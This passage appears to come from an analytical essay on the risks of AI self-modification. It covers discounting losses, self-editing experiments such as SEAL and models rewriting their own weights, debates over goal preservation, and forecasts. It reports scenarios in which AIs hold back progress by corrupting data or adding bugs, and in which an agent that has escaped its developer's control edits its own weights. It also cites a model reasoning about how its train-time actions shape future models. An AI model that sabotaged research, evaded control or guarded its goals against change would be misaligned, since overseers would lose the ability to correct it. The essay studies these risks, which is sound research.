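| 100 | 1.6 |
| 150 | 20 (everything) |

The loss grows because the agent discounts the future. At step 1, losing all 20 units from step 150 onwards counts as a loss of only 20 × 0.95^149, slightly less than 0.01. An agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 may therefore choose a series of future policies that act perfectly for 149 steps and then never do anything useful again. An agent that could not modify itself, and stayed within 0.01 of the best choice in every situation, would never lose more than 0.01 from any step onwards. More patient agents decline more slowly. With g = 0.99, the loss would not reach its maximum until about step 920.

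Tětek and colleagues studied these worst cases to find out whether anyone could guarantee an agent's behaviour, and they do not claim that such agents would usually do this badly. The total loss could also come in a rare situation instead of at a late step. With the same numbers, an agent could accept a policy that fails completely in a situation with a probability of one in 2,000, since the expected loss would still be below 0.01. Running 10,000 tests that included such situations at their natural rate would probably reveal this flaw, because about five would fail.

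Backups would also help in this model. Suppose a timer that the agent cannot alter restores the original version every 20 steps, and the original always chooses within 0.01 of the best option when it returns. The loss would then stay within about 0.03. But restoring the original would remove any useful improvements, so a real agent would do better to have the original review each new version and restore itself only when it found a fault.

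Tětek and colleagues found no such decline in agents that choose perfectly but have slightly inaccurate beliefs about the world. The loss can still be large. If the agent's probabilities are wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, their formula allows a loss of about 6.4 out of 20, but this limit is the same at step 150 as at step 1. The agent's mistakes persist but don't add up, because it chooses the best policy according to its beliefs and rejects any later policy that looks worse by the same standard. The same is true of an agent with slightly wrong goals or a slightly wrong discount factor.

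This result assumes that modifications have no side effects. In both papers, the agent names the policy it wants and gets exactly that policy, so it can choose badly, but the modification always does what the agent intended. Real edits can have severe unintended effects. For example, some single ROME edits have made whole models collapse.

If edits can fail to do what an agent intends, its inaccurate beliefs about them can cause its abilities to decline steadily. Suppose each edit destroys 1 per cent of the agent's remaining ability, but the agent believes its edits are harmless. After 100 edits it would have 37 per cent of its ability left. A simple comparison with the original agent would usually reveal the problem much earlier, since nearly 10 per cent would be lost after ten edits.

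Premise 4 is therefore probably false for most loss of competence, as long as a superintelligence edits copies of itself and keeps the undamaged original in charge of the tests. The original is most likely to miss losses that appear only in rare situations or in work it can't judge.

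## Whether earlier and weaker self-modifiers would face the risk first

An agent can catch most damage by testing a changed copy against the original, provided it can design good tests and act on the results. A weaker agent might be able to alter its own weights before it can do either. If so, the side effects of editing today's models may predict the risks of self-modification well for these earlier agents but poorly for a superintelligence.

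### Why a cautious agent would wait and others might not

In the LessWrong question *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving*, KvmanThinking (2025) argues that an AI that alters its own weights risks ending up with goals it would now reject. Becoming more capable while keeping its goals would probably require a lot of difficult philosophy and introspection, and KvmanThinking suggests that an AI able to do this could already take over the world without improving itself. On this view, weaker AIs would not modify their own weights.

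A commenter, faul_sname, replied that the first AIs to improve may be the ones that ignore or misjudge the risk. If 99 agents out of 100 refuse to build a more capable successor, the remaining one builds it, either because it doesn't care about the successor's goals or because it wrongly expects them to match its own.

The same reasoning applies to competence. Suppose each agent has a 2.3 per cent chance of mistaking a harmful edit for an improvement. If 100 agents judge the edit independently, the chance that at least one makes it is 90 per cent (1 − 0.977¹⁰⁰). Copies of one model would tend to share their mistakes, so either most of them would make the edit or none would.

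Success is also more likely when many agents try. If 100 agents each try an edit that has a 5 per cent chance of working, at least one will almost certainly improve. Side effects could therefore ruin most of the agents that edit themselves and still not stop self-modification overall.

KvmanThinking answered that any AI with goals would want its successor to pursue them, so an agent that didn't care would be very unusual. As a counterexample, faul_sname pointed to today's AI agents, which are language models that use tools in a loop until they finish a task. An agent asked to speed up a piece of code rearranges the operations and tests the result, but it is very unlikely to check whether the code will help train a rival AI.

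Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, expected repeated self-modification to end in systems that protect their goals, but thought it could start with something less coherent, such as a language model or a person. If he is right, KvmanThinking's argument describes later self-modifiers better than the first ones. However, at least one 2026 model has occasionally reasoned about how its actions in training might shape future models, according to *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, Apollo Research, 2026).

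An AI's reluctance to modify itself may not matter much. Josh Snider replied to KvmanThinking that once AIs can improve themselves, their makers will have them do it, and that earlier versions of Claude and ChatGPT had already helped create the current ones. A developer who ruins a copy of a model loses some computing time, and may not mind if the model's goals change in ways that suit the developer. Developers will therefore accept changes that a model protecting its goals would refuse.

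### Three abilities in six orders

Salib's argument that an AI has reason to fear its successor's goals applies only to an AI that has noticed the danger. He therefore considers when three abilities would emerge: improving itself, recognising the risk, and aligning the improved system with the old one's goals. These abilities could emerge in six different orders.

| Order of arrival | What the AI would do | Danger to people, at first sight |
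|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Improve itself, then pause until it can align | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognise | Improve itself without pausing | High |
| Recognise, improve, align | Wait until it can align | Low |
| Recognise, align, improve | Wait until it can improve itself | Low |
| Align, recognise, improve | Improve itself as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, recognise | Improve itself as soon as it can | High |

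Salib thinks "recognise, improve, align" is by far the most likely order, because AI usually solves easier problems before harder ones. To recognise the risk, an AI only has to know that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself, it also needs expert knowledge of machine learning. Alignment is harder still, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable system with the wrong goals than with the right ones. An AI looking for a safe improvement would probably find many unsafe ones first.

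He finds the same ranking among people. Most can follow the argument for AI risk, only a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He also argues that the orderings in which alignment comes before self-improvement are less alarming than they look, because if alignment were that easy, people would probably solve it soon too.

The order "improve, recognise, align" is worrying for weaker agents because they would start to change themselves before they recognised the risk. Salib accepts that this order could be likely if AIs improved themselves by accident or while pursuing some other goal. An agent that speeds up training code without considering what the code is for comes close to this case. He calls narrow AI tools that people use to improve AI "a serious danger", but does not count them as self-improving because they have no concept of their own goals.

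His scheme leaves out loss of competence because it treats self-improvement as a single ability that works once an AI has it. An agent that edits its weights needs at least the ability to make a change and the ability to tell whether the change helped. Recent experiments suggest that the ability to make changes can come first.

### Models that choose their own training

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model, SEAL, to write its own training material. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, called a self-edit. A training program fine-tunes the model on the list with LoRA, then tests it on questions about the passage without showing it the passage. For each of 50 passages, the researchers sampled five self-edits, kept the one that led to the best answers, and trained the model to write more like it. They did this for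 two rounds.

The model, Qwen2.5-7B, correctly answered 32.7 per cent of the questions before any fine-tuning and 33.5 per cent after fine-tuning on the passage alone. When it was also fine-tuned on its self-edits, it scored 39.7 per cent before the two rounds of training and 47.0 per cent after them. It scored slightly lower, 46.3 per cent, with material written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger OpenAI model.

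In a second experiment, a one-billion-weight Llama model chose the data and settings for its own fine-tuning on visual puzzles. After training, 72.5 per cent of its self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20 per cent before. But Zweiger and colleagues used only eight test puzzles, and picked ones they knew the model could solve with good settings.

SEAL also forgot earlier material. When Zweiger and colleagues updated the model on one passage after another, its scores on the earlier passages gradually declined, although it did not collapse. The reward had counted only questions about the new passage, so the model had never learned to write self-edits that preserved older knowledge. A weak self-modifier could easily make the same mistake, improving the abilities it measures while losing others.

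Later work offers partial remedies. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate to SEAL that tests each self-edit and rejects it or scales it down if it would cause too much forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model forgets much less if it also trains on text like its original training data, and that the model can write this text itself. This works only if the model has enough spare capacity. Most of the experiments taught a single new task to models with at most 46 million weights.

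*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tested repeated updates on Qwen3 models with four and eight billion weights. Earlier facts survived much better when the researchers taught later facts through varied examples instead of one repeated statement. Varying the examples for the earlier facts had no clear effect on whether they survived. An agent could therefore protect its old knowledge by teaching itself each new fact through varied examples.

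Even careful updates can quickly use up a model's capacity to learn. The method in *In-Cell Learning* (2026) keeps each weight within a narrow range so that the compressed file in which the model is distributed never changes. Each update uses a share of the remaining room. The paper estimates from a run of four tasks that the model could learn about 2.9 times as much in total as it learned in the first task, and would use 90 per cent of that capacity within twelve updates.

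### Models that write their own weights

In SEAL, the model chooses the lesson but a training program changes the weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had models make the changes directly. They gave four Qwen3.5 models of different sizes a program for reading and changing their own weights, along with their graded answers to mathematics problems. Each model could run code 200 times and could test itself or inspect its internal signals 20 times, but it could not train itself. All four had the same visible fault of running out of tokens before finishing many of their answers.

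| Size of model | What it did to its own weights | Score on unseen problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | Made no edit | Unchanged |
| 4 billion | Added random noise, kept adding edits as its tests failed, then withdrew them all | Unchanged |
| 9 billion | Added random noise and submitted the result | Fell from 47.5% to 0% |
| 27 billion, first session | Tested an edit and withdrew it | Unchanged |
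| 27 billion, second session | Slightly weakened one direction in an early layer | Rose from 57.2% to 58.3% |

The nine-billion-weight model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not show whether it had lost the ability to solve others. Both middle-sized models could change their weights but did not use tests properly. An early self-modifier with that combination would be a danger to itself. But each of the smaller models had only one session on its own weights, so the pattern may be partly due to chance.

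In eight further sessions with the largest model, the researchers' program tested each edit the model proposed keeping, using problems the model could not see. The model then decided whether to submit the edit. It submitted three edits, which raised its score by 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 percentage points, and submitted nothing in the other five sessions. The smallest of these gains could easily be due to chance.

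The best edit reduced the share of unfinished answers from 33.6 to 26.1 per cent, so most of the gain probably came from finishing more answers rather than from better reasoning. The edited model got 439 answers right that the original got wrong, but it also got 182 wrong that the original got right. Some of those 182 may be ordinary variation between runs. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains do not show what happens when a model builds one edit on another. Mathematics scores also would not reveal damage to other abilities.

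Fan and colleagues also asked the models to repair damaged copies of themselves. Random noise in eight rows of a single table had reduced the largest model's score from 58.5 per cent to zero. The undamaged model found the faulty table and capped its extreme values, but it also changed 19 healthy tables. The repaired copy scored 33 per cent. It would have scored 55 per cent if the model had changed only the faulty table.

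The sessions that produced the largest gains each took a few hours on a single graphics processor, so weight edits are attractive to an agent with little computing power, such as one that has escaped its developer's control. Such an agent could not train a successor, and it might have room for only a few backups and tests. The kind of damage that edits cause in today's models is therefore a more realistic danger for it than for a superintelligence with its own data centres.

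### The plateau that has not appeared

If AIs recognise the risk before they can align their successors, Salib expects progress to pause at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way". He thinks AIs could cooperate to hold back, for example by showing each other their code. They might also slow human researchers by corrupting data or adding bugs. But he accepts that people could push ahead without the AIs' consent.

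AI progress continued in 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that this length was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours on a newer set of tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. Anthropic's figures show that AI also does much of the work of building its successors.

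Today's models can explain the risk and still help to build their successors, which counts against Salib's assumption that an AI that recognises the risk will hold back. This does not strictly refute him, because the models still do worse than people at some tasks and do not decide whether development continues. Perhaps they have no lasting goals, or do not expect their successors' goals to conflict with theirs. The speed of progress also makes it unlikely that AIs are sabotaging the research on a large scale.

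### How long the intermediate stage might last

The risky stage begins when AIs can change their own weights and ends when they can reliably foresee or detect the damage. Fan and colleagues' results suggest that it has begun on a small scale. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, all the forecasters think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development down. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

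If AIs that good at research soon learned to understand their own weights, the stage might last only a year or two. The forecasts do not cover that last step, which could take longer. Other forecasters expect slower progress. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens by 2100. The median expert's answer was 2050. This milestone is broader than replacing AI researchers, and the survey ran in April and May, before METR's latest results.

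The risk at this stage depends more on the number of modifications than on the number of years. If developers and their AIs made ten modifications a day for two years, they would make 7,300. If one in 1,000 did serious damage that the tests missed, there would be about seven such modifications. Research that went ten times as fast might shorten the stage to about ten weeks, but it could still produce the same 7,300 modifications, and people would have much less time to notice damage that takes months to appear.
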